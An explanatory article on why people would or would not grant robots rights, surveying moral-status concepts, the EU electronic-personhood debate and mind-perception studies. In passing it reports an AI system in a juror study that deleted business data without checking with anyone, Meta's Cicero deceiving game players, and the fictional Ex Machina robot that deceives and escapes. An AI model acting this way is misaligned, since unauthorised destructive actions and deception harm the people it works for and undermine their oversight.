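# Why people would or would not grant rights to robots: the moral psychology and how it is measured

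## What it means to grant a robot rights

Robot rights are moral or legal entitlements that a robot itself would hold. Philosophers and lawyers have argued since at least the 1980s about whether a machine could have them. Psychologists and researchers in human–robot interaction instead study what ordinary people think they owe to robots and which mental processes lead them to think so.

Researchers mostly measure support for robot rights by asking people. In *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2022) asked people to rate, from one to seven, how strongly they opposed or favoured statements beginning "Robots should have the right to…". These included rights concerning decision-making, energy, voting, property and protection from abuse. The statements don't specify whether the right is moral or legal, who would have to honour it, or what sort of robot would have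 it. Respondents have to fill in these details themselves, so two people can give the same rating and mean quite different things.

### Patients, agents and persons

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, so they must take its interests into account. A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly, and that others can hold responsible for what it does. A healthy adult is both, but a newborn is only a patient because it cannot act rightly or wrongly.

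Moral standing means counting morally for one's own sake, and not only as someone's property or tool. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal, which has moral standing if there is some reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's own sake, whatever the effects on anyone else. Standing and patiency usually go together but are not quite the same. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, can give a dog's pain full weight without holding that kicking the dog *wrongs* it.

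A right is more definite than either. The core of most rights is what lawyers call a claim. A has a claim on B if and only if B has a duty *to A* to do or not do something. An employee has a claim on the employer for wages, and a child has a claim on everyone else not to be abused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* follows the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld in listing three other components of rights. A person has a privilege to do something if they have no duty not to do it. A power is the ability to change one's own or other people's rights and duties, and an immunity is protection from someone else's power.

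These distinctions matter for robots because survey items cover different kinds of rights. A right against abuse would require everyone to refrain from abusing the robot, while a right to energy would require someone to supply it. A robot that could vote or sign contracts would hold a power, since its acts would change what humans may and must do. A respondent could therefore consistently accept a robot's right against abuse and reject its right to vote.

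Moral rights rest on moral reasons, whereas legal rights exist because a legal system creates them, so one can exist without the other. Even within the law, a right may be valid without being justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* gives the example of a right that a court recognises by mistake. Legal personhood is the status of holding legal rights and duties in one's own name. An entity can have it without a body or a mind, as a corporation does. Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court described the corporation in 1819 as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law".

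Four cases pull these terms apart. The entries below give common views, several of which philosophers dispute.

| | Infant | Dog | Company | Household robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral patient | Yes | Yes, because it can suffer | No, apart from the people in it | Disputed; no, if feeling is necessary and it has none |
| Moral agent | Not yet | No | Disputed | Usually no; its makers and users answer for it |
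| Moral standing | Yes, in full | Yes, but how much is disputed | No, it matters for people's sake | Disputed |
| Moral rights | Yes, for instance against abuse | Many people think so | Only through its members | Disputed |
| Legal rights | Yes | Varies by country | Yes, to property and contracts | None as a rule |
| Legal person | Yes | Generally no | Yes | No |

A company has legal personhood and a set of legal rights, though nobody supposes that it can feel pain. Its rights exist to protect human interests. Robots could receive legal personhood on the same terms, and a voter could favour this without believing that robots have any inner life. Dogs, by contrast, have moral standing but, in most places, no legal personhood.

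Most people believe that babies have the same full moral standing as adults, and that most animals have less. Philosophers have had great difficulty finding a capacity that would justify both beliefs, because many animals match or outdo a newborn at most things. Perhaps people judge standing partly by membership of the human species, and not by capacities alone. If so, a robot would remain at a disadvantage however much it appeared to feel.

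### Whose opinion, and for whose sake

*From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* (Banks, 2021) separates three easily confused questions: whether anyone can wrong a robot, whether people ought to protect robots, and whether people think either of these is true. Whether a robot can be wronged, and so be a moral patient, depends on its properties, such as emotions or consciousness. Whether it should be a moral patient is an ethical question, which some ethicists answer without considering those properties. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has argued that giving robots moral status would itself be immoral because they would then compete with humans for resources. The third question concerns only the observer. In Banks's terms, a robot is a *perceived* moral patient when someone's mental picture of it includes a belief that it can benefit or suffer at the hands of others.

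The psychology of robot rights studies only how people perceive robots. If most people did not see robots as moral patients, they could still be wrong, as past majorities were when they denied the moral standing of foreigners, women and disabled people. Likewise, widespread sympathy for robots would not show that robots feel.

A clear "yes" to protecting robots can reflect either direct concern, which is concern for the robot for its own sake, or indirect concern, where the robot matters because of somebody else. Suppose a man kicks a robot dog to pieces. Objecting that he has harmed the robot expresses direct concern. Objecting that the robot belonged to his neighbour, or that a man who enjoys this may go on to treat living creatures badly, expresses indirect concern.

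The argument from character is old. Immanuel Kant thought that animals lacked moral standing, but that people should still avoid cruelty to them because it could breed cruelty to humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such reasons may be good reasons to treat a being *as if* it had standing, but they are not for that being's sake. The same entry warns against inferring that a being has standing merely because a right exists.

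De Graaf and colleagues found that answers about a right against abuse went together with answers about energy and updates, and suggested that respondents may have been thinking of damage to other people's property. If so, the item measured respect for owners. Researchers cannot distinguish this from compassion with a questionnaire that doesn't ask respondents for their reasons.

### Three grounds for robot rights

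Defenders of robot rights disagree about what would justify them. The most familiar justification is patiency, an idea that descends from Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who held that what matters about an animal is whether it can suffer, not whether it can reason or talk. Rights based on patiency protect their holder from harm. De Graaf and colleagues state the obvious objection, that robots cannot suffer and do not value things. Banks reports that some philosophers are less sure and allow that a robot might have processes analogous to emotion or self-awareness that humans cannot detect.

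Personhood is a more demanding basis for rights. Persons are rational and certain things matter to them, so their rights protect them from harm and also let them develop and live the kind of life they value. In 1985, the researcher Robert Freitas proposed a test for personhood that does not mention pain. Under his test, a self-aware robot should count as a "robot person" if it could speak a language and recognise moral alternatives.

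The philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh argue that a robot's standing depends on how people relate to it, how they respond to it socially, and what value it has for them, rather than on the robot's own properties, as both of these grounds assume. This social-relational view avoids having to settle whether the machine is conscious. But it is hard to reconcile with the usual definition of standing, on which the reasons that standing creates apply to every moral agent, whatever their relationships. A parent has special reasons to care for a child, for example, but a stranger still must not harm that child. If a robot matters because a family has grown fond of it, it isn't obvious what a burglar owes the robot beyond what he owes the family. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would presumably answer that this objection assumes what they dispute, that a being has its status before anyone relates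 to it.

The three positions make different predictions about when ordinary people will grant rights to robots. If people think like Bentham, their willingness should depend on how much feeling they see in robots, which researchers on mind perception call experience. If they base rights on personhood, it should depend on how much thought, self-control and moral judgement they see. If the relational philosophers are right about people, a robot's place in someone's life should matter more than what that person believes goes on inside it. These predictions are hard to test separately because a person who lives with a friendly robot may also come to see feeling in it.

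### Electronic persons

Public opinion entered this debate through a dispute about who should pay for accidents. In 2016 the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might have the status of "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations". The following February, Parliament adopted a narrower resolution that dropped the word "rights" from the description of that status (European Parliament, 2017). Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of handling damage by robots, including compulsory insurance, compensation funds and, "in the long run", a legal status for robots as electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". It also noted that, at least for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human.

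So the proposal resembled company law more than animal protection, but its opponents still saw a threat to human rights. Nathalie Nevejans, a lecturer in law at the University of Artois in France, drafted an open letter to the Commission. Her call for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (2018), described electronic personhood as a drift to be fought. Euronews (2018) reported that more than 150 experts had signed a text calling the idea "nonsensical and non-pragmatic". By 8 June the number had reached 257, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a RENFORCE Blog post by a legal scholar who had signed.

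The signatories thought that Parliament had overrated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction. They also argued that a robot whose legal status derived from that of a natural person would hold human rights, such as a right to dignity and a right to its own integrity, in the passage that Gizmodo quoted. They found the legal models of the company and the trust no more suitable. The two sides were partly addressing different questions, since Parliament had asked about liability and the signatories responded about dignity. The issue was still being discussed in October, when Pope Leo XIV (2026) warned in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* that granting AI systems rights or legal personality risks obscuring human responsibility.

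A remark in the RENFORCE Blog post amounts to a psychological hypothesis, that people's answers about robot rights might depend in part on which film supplies their image of a robot. In *Bicentennial Man* (1999) the robot is warm and funny, while in *Ex Machina* (2014) it deceives a man who trusts it and escapes. In 2018 there was little evidence on such points. De Graaf and colleagues said they ran a survey because lawyers, philosophers and policymakers had debated robot rights without reliable data on public opinion. Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2022), in *Should Robots Have Standing?*, likewise held that experts should not decide these matters alone.

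### A simple argument about what people will say

A natural first guess about the public runs as follows.

1. People grant rights to a being when they think that someone could wrong it.
2. The more feeling they see in a being, the more they think that someone could wrong it.
3. They see little feeling in robots.
4. So they will grant robots few rights.

The argument is plausible, but it can fail at several points. Its conclusion follows only if step 1 means that people grant rights only to beings they think someone could wrong. This is false of legal rights, since companies have them. People may also accept a robot's "right" to electricity or software updates because the robot is useless without them, not because they think withholding them would wrong it. The argument is therefore most likely to hold for rights meant to protect the holder for its own sake.

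Step 2 makes rights depend on feeling alone. If people also give weight to reasoning or moral agency, a clever and conscientious robot might earn some rights without feeling anything. It is also uncertain whether perceived feeling comes before moral concern. Banks cites 2013 work by Ward and colleagues suggesting that watching something suffer may lead people to infer that it has a mind. In that case, perceived feeling would be partly a result of moral concern, not just its source.

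Step 3 describes public opinion, which could change as machines do. The argument also leaves out differences between people. Two respondents might see the same small amount of feeling in a robot and still disagree about its rights, because one cares more about being a moral person or has a wider moral circle (the set of beings someone thinks deserve moral concern).

### Reading the numbers

Studies of these steps use agreement scales, which record opinions as numbers. On a seven-point scale, four is the midpoint, so an average of five means that people lean mildly in favour.

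A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of answers move together. It ranges from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (they rise in step). De Graaf and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 between how humanlike people pictured a robot to be and how well they expected robots to interact with their surroundings, a weak tendency with many exceptions.

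Factor analysis groups questions that each person tends to answer similarly. If people who favour a robot's right to vote also tend to favour its right to own property, but their answers about energy don't follow the same pattern, the analysis will put voting and property in one group and energy in another. The researchers then name each group based on their own interpretation.

A standardised coefficient, written β, comes from a model that predicts one answer from several others. It is the predicted change in that answer, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. If β is 0.4, the model predicts that people who score one standard deviation higher on perceived feeling, but the same on the other predictors, will score 0.4 of a standard deviation higher on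 willingness to grant rights.

Variance explained is the share of the differences between respondents that the predictors account for. With a single predictor, it equals the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.4 explains 16 percent. "Explained" does not mean "caused". For example, people may be readier to see feeling in robots because they already want robots to have rights.

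## The mind people see in a robot

Mind perception is the attribution of mental capacities to another being. It includes how much feeling people see in robots, which may affect what they think they owe them. People can't observe another mind directly, so they rely on behaviour, appearance and what they already believe about beings of that kind. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) investigated which broad kinds of mental capacity people distinguish when they compare very different beings. In most later work on how people see robots' minds, researchers have either used their findings or disputed them.

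### The 2007 survey

Respondents saw a photograph and a short description of each of the survey's thirteen characters. Seven were living humans: a seven-week fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a recently dead woman, a frog, a pet dog, a wild chimpanzee, God, and a robot called Kismet. Kismet's description was generous, presenting it as a "sociable" robot that perceives natural social signals and replies with its gaze, face, posture and babbling.

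Each respondent compared many pairs of characters on a single question. Those who picked the pain survey, for example, marked on a five-point scale which of the two characters was more capable of feeling pain. Eighteen surveys covered mental capacities such as hunger, fear, memory and planning, and six covered personal judgments. Gray and colleagues analysed 2,399 completed surveys from volunteers who had found the site through links. Most of the volunteers were white and Christian.

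They then averaged the ratings, which gave each of the thirteen characters one score on each of the eighteen capacities, and ran a factor analysis to find capacities on which the characters ranked in much the same order. The analysis produced two dimensions, experience and mental agency (which the researchers simply called "agency"). Each capacity has a loading on each dimension, which is the correlation between that capacity and that dimension. Hunger had a loading of 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on mental agency, and fear, pain and pleasure also belonged mainly to experience. Self-control had a loading of 0.97 on mental agency and 0.18 on experience, and memory and planning also belonged mainly to mental agency. Consciousness loaded almost equally on both, at 0.71 and 0.69, so asking people whether a robot is conscious does not cleanly measure how much feeling they see in it.

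According to Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, respondents rated the robot Kismet higher on mental agency than on experience. They placed its agency between the chimpanzee's and the five-year-old's, and its experience at about the level of the dead woman's. They rated the dog higher on experience than on agency.

Two of the six personal judgments bear on morality. In one, respondents chose which of two characters would more deserve punishment if both had caused a person's death. Across the thirteen characters, the answers correlated at 0.82 with mental agency and only 0.22 with experience. In the other, respondents chose which character it would be more painful to harm if they had to harm one. These answers correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with mental agency. So people tend to hold a being more responsible the better they think it can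 plan and control itself, and to be more reluctant to hurt it the more they think it can feel. This is the main evidence for linking mental agency to moral agency, and experience to moral patiency.

The survey is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Each correlation rests on thirteen points, each of them an average. The correlations show that people would more strongly dislike hurting characters they credit with more feeling, but not that a person who sees more feeling in Kismet than their neighbour does will be more reluctant to harm it. The harm question also asked about the respondent's own discomfort, which could come from a fondness for dogs as easily as from a belief that dogs can be wronged. *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) later described the survey as having asked whether the characters deserved moral rights, but none of the survey's six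 judgments mentioned rights.

### Mental agency and moral agency

In the 2007 survey, experience was linked to being a moral patient, a being that others must not harm. Mental agency was linked to deserving punishment, which makes a being liable but does not protect it. Writers on robot rights sometimes wrongly take these findings to mean that experience and mental agency make a being a moral agent, which therefore deserves rights. A baby is not a moral agent, so its claim to protection cannot come from moral agency. The survey didn't test whether moral agency might give a robot some rights in another way.

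People can also confuse mental agency with moral agency. Mental agency is the capacity to plan, remember and control oneself, and a being could have it without being answerable for its acts. Ladak and colleagues asked people to rate fourteen AI systems on both. Cicero, a Meta program that negotiates with and deceives human players in the strategy game Diplomacy, was rated highest for mental agency, but for moral agency it ranked above only a vacuum cleaner and a chess program. A Tesla self-driving car was rated highest for moral agency, so anyone judging by planning ability would have wrongly expected people to hold Cicero most responsible. Ladak and colleagues suggest that the severity of possible harm may explain the difference, since a car can kill someone, unlike a program that plays a board game.

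The 2007 survey included morality among its eighteen "mental capacities" and defined it as telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing. This item had a loading of 0.93 on mental agency. The high correlation between mental agency and deserving punishment may therefore come partly from counting a moral capacity as a mental one.

Ladak and colleagues avoided this by measuring perceived experience, mental agency, moral patiency and moral agency separately, each on a scale from 0 to 100. For AI systems, each extra point of perceived experience predicted 0.43 of a point more moral patiency, compared with 0.20 for each point of mental agency. The two coefficients for moral agency were nearly equal, at 0.26 for experience and 0.28 for mental agency. So the 2007 pairing of experience with moral patiency holds up fairly well for machines, and this is the half that matters most for robot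 rights. The pairing of mental agency with moral agency does not hold up.

### One dimension, two, three or five

*Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017) argued that people had misinterpreted the 2007 survey. Its respondents compared characters on one capacity at a time, which shows how people rank beings but reveals little about which capacities they think belong together. Suppose everyone believes that dogs feel both joy and pain and that robots feel neither. Joy and pain will then produce the same ranking, and the analysis will put them in one dimension. But if asked about a beetle on its own, many people might say it feels pain but not joy.

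Weisman and colleagues had each participant rate one being on forty capacities. They began with a beetle and a robot, because people disagree about the mental capacities of both, and later used twenty-one entities ranging from a stapler to an adult. The capacities formed three groups each time. "Body" included hunger, pain, tiredness and free will. "Heart" included pride, guilt, embarrassment and telling right from wrong. "Mind" included seeing, remembering and working toward a goal. Capacities for experience and capacities for mental agency were each spread across all three groups.

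To test whether the longer list explained the difference, they used their forty capacities in the original paired-comparison format. They found something close to experience and mental agency again, so the format had caused the difference. That result is the best reason to stop asking which structure is true. People seem to use something like experience and mental agency when they compare a robot with a dog, and something like body, heart and mind when they think about a robot by itself.

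Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, objected that the 2007 "agency" dimension combined dissimilar capacities, grouping planning and self-control with memory, morality and recognising emotions. Using a wider range of capacities, Malle found three dimensions: affect (feelings and bodily needs), moral and mental regulation (having values, deliberating and choosing), and reality interaction (perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating). Under some conditions, affect split into negative and positive feelings, and regulation into moral and social thinking, giving five dimensions. Malle thinks robots are especially useful for this research, as a "projection screen" for people's general ideas about minds, because it is such an open question what minds robots really have.

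By contrast, Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, found that a single dimension, running from no mind to a highly developed one, accounted for 80 to 85 percent of the variance in all four of their studies. Their student participants each rated about forty entities on every capacity. Some rated one entity at a time and others one capacity at a time, but the order made no real difference. The studies used only eleven capacities in total, and the researchers acknowledge that a longer list might have changed the result. The range of entities may also have mattered, because almost any mental capacity will increase from rocks and chairs to human adults.

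The two data sets are more alike than the dispute suggests. Weisman and colleagues report that the original analysis of the 2007 data attributed 88 percent of the variance to experience and 8 percent to mental agency. Those figures must come from before rotation, the step in which analysts turn the axes so that each capacity lies near one of them. The published loadings imply about 48 percent each after rotation. Both data sets therefore contain one large dimension, and the disagreement is largely over whether to keep a small second one. The second dimension is probably worth keeping for robots, because a single dimension describes them badly.

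None of these studies asked about rights, so the last column here is inference.

| | Dimensions | What it would mean for a robot's rights |
|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | Experience; mental agency | A robot could become much cleverer without gaining protection from harm |
| Weisman and colleagues | Body; heart; mind | Seeing and sensing would count for little; a chatbot might gain a "heart" without a body that hurts |
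| Malle | Affect; moral and mental regulation; reality interaction | Skill at perceiving and talking would not by itself make a robot seem principled |
| Tzelios and colleagues | More or less mind | Any added capacity could raise a robot's whole standing |

According to the 2007 account, people see almost no experience in robots. Yet Weisman and colleagues' participants readily agreed that a robot can see things and sense temperatures, which are experiences in a broad sense. They denied it free will and a sense of right and wrong, which belong with agency. The capacities they denied fell mostly under body and heart. Researchers who measure "experience" will therefore conclude that people attribute a good deal of it to robots if their items are about vision, but little if they are about pain.

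All these structures also come largely from North American and other Western samples. In *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, Willard and McNamara (2019) found the usual two dimensions among American adults and Canadian students. In Fiji, they found a third dimension, made up of items about social relationships, among both indigenous Fijians and Fijians of Indian descent. If people in some societies treat relating to others as part of having a mind, they may distinguish less sharply between a robot's inner properties and its place in someone's life than philosophers who debate the distinction do.

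### Two senses of being human

In research on dehumanisation, the psychologist Nick Haslam makes a similar division between two senses of humanness. *Human uniqueness* consists of what separates people from other animals, such as rationality, self-control and moral sensibility. *Human nature* consists of what people regard as deep and typical in our species, such as emotion and warmth, much of which we share with animals. Denying people human uniqueness likens them to animals, and denying them human nature likens them to machines.

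Haslam's human uniqueness roughly corresponds to mental agency, and his human nature to experience. Gray, Young and Waytz list his scheme among several that resemble their own. But Haslam's human nature also includes individuality and openness to new things, which are not feelings, and Weisman and colleagues consider theories of dehumanisation richer than a simple denial of experience or agency.

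When we call a cold person robotic, we treat the robot as the standard example of something that lacks human nature. Someone can accept that a robot reasons well and controls itself without questioning that stereotype, and in the 2007 findings feeling matters most for protection. But people may not welcome a robot that does seem to feel. Weisman and colleagues cite earlier work by Gray and Wegner in which greater perceived experience in robots, but not greater mental agency, made people uneasy.

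### Is mind perception the essence of morality?

Gray, Young and Waytz turned the link between mind and morality into a general theory. It can be set out like this.

1. People recognise immorality by matching events to a mental template, in which an agent intentionally makes a patient suffer.
2. To see something as the agent is to see mental agency in it, and to see something as the patient is to see experience in it.
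3. Whenever people judge an act immoral, even one with no obvious victim, they perceive somebody who suffers.
4. So all moral judgment depends on perceiving minds.

The theory predicts that if people see no experience in a robot, they cannot see it as a moral patient, and so will not think that anyone has wronged it.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and Gray, Young and Waytz offer several kinds of evidence for it. When about a hundred people from various cultures had to name one immoral act, 51 percent named killing, rape or some other direct harm. In another study, participants read about someone burning a flag and then rated how painful it would be to cut a finger or stub a toe. Those who thought the flag burning more immoral also rated the injuries as more painful, but did not rate unpleasant foods as more disgusting. This suggests that thinking about wrongdoing brings suffering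 to mind in particular, not just bad feeling in general. The theory also predicts moral typecasting, the tendency to see a being as either an agent or a patient.

The obvious counterexample to premise 3 is harmless wrongdoing. Many people condemn sex between adult siblings even after hearing that the pair used contraception, enjoyed it and came to no harm. Gray, Young and Waytz answer that these people may still perceive harm intuitively, as someone on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon can feel terror while knowing that the glass will hold. They may be right, but if harm that people explicitly deny still counts as perceived harm, it is hard to say what could refute the premise.

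Judgments of character raise a problem closer to robots. Gray, Young and Waytz discuss research in which people judged a man who beat a cat more harshly than a man who beat his wife. People thought beating the cat was less harmful, but it seemed to reveal a worse character. Gray, Young and Waytz reply that judging character requires reading intentions, so perceiving minds is still essential. But the mind people perceive in this case is the attacker's. If perceiving the attacker's mind is enough, people could condemn a man, out of indirect concern, for torturing a robot in which they see no mind, and the firm prediction fails.

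The theory also holds that people who see a wrongdoer tend to assume there is a suffering victim. This offers a reason why moral concern might lead people to see feeling in something, as the work of Ward and colleagues suggested. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites findings that people attribute a capacity for pain to harmed digital avatars, and that imagining others treating a robot kindly leads people to see more mind in it.

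Ladak and colleagues' participants saw hardly any mind in a river but gave it high moral patiency, which does not fit a close link between the two. They may have been thinking of the fish and the people who depend on the river, because the questions asked how wrong it would be to harm it but not for whose sake. The ratings of robots are ambiguous in the same way. In any case, the link between perceived mind and moral patiency is looser for machines than "essence" suggests. Perceived experience and mental agency together explained 18 percent of the variation in the moral patiency of AI systems. A model that also covered animals, people and objects, and allowed for AI systems being a different type of entity, explained 48 percent. Some of the gap is to be expected, because the ratings of AI experience were all near zero and so left little variation that could explain differences in moral patiency.

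The theory, then, looks too strong as a claim about all of morality. There is decent support for its narrower claim that people who see more feeling in a machine tend to think its treatment matters more.

### How much mind people see in current machines

Kismet is an old robot, and the 2007 survey predates today's more capable chatbots. Ladak and colleagues offer the best recent test of the claim that people see little feeling in robots. They recruited 975 Americans, matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and had each of them rate thirteen of twenty-six entities. Fourteen of the entities were real AI systems, from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to ChatGPT. The questions about experience concerned physical or emotional pain and pleasure.

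| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Lowest of all 26 | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Roomba, 5 | Jennie, 17 | Plate, 4 | 97 |
| Mental agency | Jennie, 22 | Cicero, 39 | Rock, 4 | 94 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba, 18 | Jennie, 36 | Rock, 12 | 95 |
| Moral agency | Roomba, 23 | Self-driving car, 55 | Plate, 9 | 94 |

People saw little feeling in these machines. ChatGPT's ratings for experience did not differ reliably from a rock's. Even Jennie, a robotic puppy built to comfort people, was rated far below an ant. Replika, a companion chatbot, and Sophia, a humanoid robot, scored a little above most of the other machines.

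Jennie is the most informative case because it ranked last of the fourteen systems for mental agency but first for both experience and moral patiency, as one would expect if seeming to feel matters more than seeming to think. However, the four systems rated highest for moral patiency (Jennie, Sophia, an industrial robot dog called Spot and the self-driving car) all have bodies, so the ratings may instead reflect a dislike of smashing lifelike or expensive objects. A supplementary analysis by Ladak and colleagues suggests that concern for owners is unlikely to explain their findings, but their two questions about patiency could not fully separate concern for the machine from concern for the people associated with it.

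The table also shows that people attribute some moral patiency to machines they think feel little. The model for AI systems predicts a patiency of about 17 for a machine with zero experience and zero mental agency. Part of that may come from how people use a slider, since they gave a rock 12. Every AI system still ranked below an ant, so the results still support the conclusion that people will see robots as weak candidates for protection.

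In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to some harm, and then to rate the AI systems they use in daily life. Two thirds gave these systems the lowest possible rating for both feeling pain and feeling pleasure, even though chatbots by late 2026 were far more capable than the ones Ladak and colleagues asked about. The samples and questions differ too much to measure a trend, but nothing here suggests that greater ability has made machines seem sentient to most people, though a minority in national surveys thinks some already are.

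The same participants were more willing to treat AI as responsible. Of the 190 whose answers passed a check in both of their cases, 36 percent assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one. One participant put most of the blame on a system that had deleted business data "without checking with anyone first". Blame was only weakly correlated with the mental agency (0.12) and experience (0.11) people saw in AI, and neither correlation differed reliably from zero. The comparison is imperfect, because participants blamed the systems in the stories but rated the minds of systems they knew. Still, the result fits the case of Cicero in showing that people can hold a machine at fault without first attributing the relevant kind of mind to it.

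Low ratings can also change. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues showed Americans without specialist knowledge a video of under five minutes about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The video presented the models as machines, tools or companions, and a fourth group saw no video. Participants then rated the models on forty mental capacities. Those who saw the companion version attributed more of these capacities to the models than the other groups did, and a second study nine months later found the same. The machine and tool versions did not change the ratings, perhaps because most viewers already thought of the models that way.

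People's answers on a questionnaire may also differ from how they respond to a robot in front of them. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) describes earlier research in which most indirect signs that people saw a mind in a robot, such as their predictions of its behaviour, did not match the mental capacities they explicitly attributed to it. Only the indirect signs concerning feelings matched.

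## When people think a robot can be wronged

When people rate a robot's ability to feel and their moral concern for it in the same sitting, researchers can see whether the two are correlated, but they need experiments to learn whether one causes the other. Some experiments change the robot, for instance by giving it emotions or a human shape, and test whether people become less willing to harm it. Others change how someone treats the same robot.

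### Eleven features at once

Earlier experiments usually varied only one or two features of a robot, so researchers could not tell whether a human shape mattered more than, say, good behaviour. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) compared 11 features in a conjoint experiment, a study in which people judge descriptions whose features vary at random. Their 1,163 participants were US residents recruited through Prolific, a website that finds people to take surveys.

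Participants first read an explanation of moral consideration, with the example that people tend to think it very wrong to harm a child but not very wrong to harm a rock. They then saw 13 pairs of "artificial beings", a term that covered existing and possible future robots, computer programs and virtual copies of human brains. For each pair, they chose which being it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each participant saw only seven of the 11 features, the same seven in every pair, with levels that changed at random from pair to pair.

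Some people think machines can never feel, so the researchers described only what the beings did. For example, they defined "emotion expression" as the extent to which a being expresses emotions. Participants were free to infer real feelings behind the expression.

An invented pair shows how the method works.

| Feature | Being A | Being B |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | To a great extent | Not at all |
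| Expresses emotions | Not at all | Somewhat |
| Body | None | Human-like |
| Uses human language | To a great extent | To a great extent |
| Autonomous | Somewhat | Not at all |
| Complex program | Somewhat | To a great extent |
| Purpose | Work for a business | Social companionship |

If a participant picks B, the reason may be its body, its emotions or its sympathetic job, and we can't tell which from one choice. The researchers score B as 1 and A as 0, and score all 30,238 descriptions in the experiment the same way. To estimate the effect of moral judgment, they compare how often people chose beings that act on moral judgments "to a great extent" with how often they chose beings that do so "not at all". The researchers assigned these levels at random, so the two groups have much the same mix of bodies, purposes and other traits, and any difference in how often people chose them must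 come from moral judgment.

That difference was 23.7 percentage points. People chose one being from each pair, so the overall average is 50 percent, and the three levels of moral judgment appeared equally often. The published effects therefore imply that people chose about 38 percent of the beings without moral judgment, 50 percent of those with some and 62 percent of those with a lot.

If the effects simply add up, people should choose B more often than A in the invented pair, even though A has the feature with the largest single effect. A gains 23.7 points for moral judgment, 11.3 for language, 6.2 for autonomy and 5.5 for complexity, but loses 9.9 for working for a business, for a total of 36.8. B gains 10.1 for emotion, 15.9 for its body, 11.3 for language and 9.1 for complexity, for a total of 46.4.

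Here are all the effects, in percentage points. Unless the table states otherwise, the comparison is with a being that lacks the feature.

| Feature | Somewhat | To a great extent |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgment | 11.3 | 23.7 |
| Emotion expression | 10.1 | 22.1 |
| Emotion recognition | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| Cooperation with humans | 9.9 | 17.6 |
| Body | 6.6 (robot-like) | 15.9 (human-like) |
| Tries to avoid damage | 6.7 | 12.2 |
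| Human language | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| Autonomy | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| Complexity of program | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| Intelligence | Baseline | 8.4 |
| Purpose, compared with social companionship | | Scientific experiments −8.2; business −9.9; entertainment −11.5 |

Every feature had a reliable effect. Moral judgment and emotion expression had the strongest effects and did not differ reliably from each other. Emotion recognition, cooperation and a human-like body formed a middle group. Intelligence looks weak only because its scale started at "somewhat". The scale left out having no intelligence because such a being could hardly recognise emotions or avoid damage. The fair comparison is with the same step up from "somewhat" for other features, which added 7.5 points for emotion recognition and 3.6 for complexity.

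Four of the five largest effects come from features that help a machine get on well with people. Ladak, Harris and Anthis call this prosociality, and they suggest that people see AI as a threat to their jobs, identity and even survival. People would then care about a machine only if it means well. On this reading, step 2 of the argument, that perceiving more feeling in a being leads people to think it can be wronged, leaves out much of what shapes their judgment.

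The results do not establish that reading, because participants may still have been responding to signs of feeling. Expressing emotions is the most direct such sign on the list, and it ranked almost at the top. Participants may also have inferred feeling from a machine's ability to recognise emotions in others. Avoiding damage had only about half the effect of expressing emotions, but this is weak evidence that pain matters little. A robot vacuum cleaner avoids damage when it stops at the top of the stairs, and few people would conclude that it fears the fall. Moral judgment is harder to explain this way. It is an ability of moral agents, so if only feeling mattered, we would not expect it to rank at the top.

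The experiment measures which of two machines people would rather spare, not whether they think either could be wronged. A participant who thought harming a robot was no worse than breaking a toaster still had to choose 13 times. People may also have imagined different acts, such as kicking a robot but deleting a program, which could inflate the effect of having a body. The researchers asked 20 more people about this, and almost half explained their choices by saying that some beings seemed more human. These people understood "harm" broadly, as any physical or psychological damage. But something that cannot be wronged can still be damaged, so the choices may not show that people think a robot can be wronged.

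### Sacrificing a robot that feels

Sari Nijssen and colleagues asked people whether they would sacrifice a robot to save a group of humans. According to *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), a news release from Radboud University in the Netherlands, participants found the choice harder the more human the robot seemed. They were also less likely to sacrifice a robot if the researchers had presented it as a conscious being with thoughts, experiences, pain and emotions.

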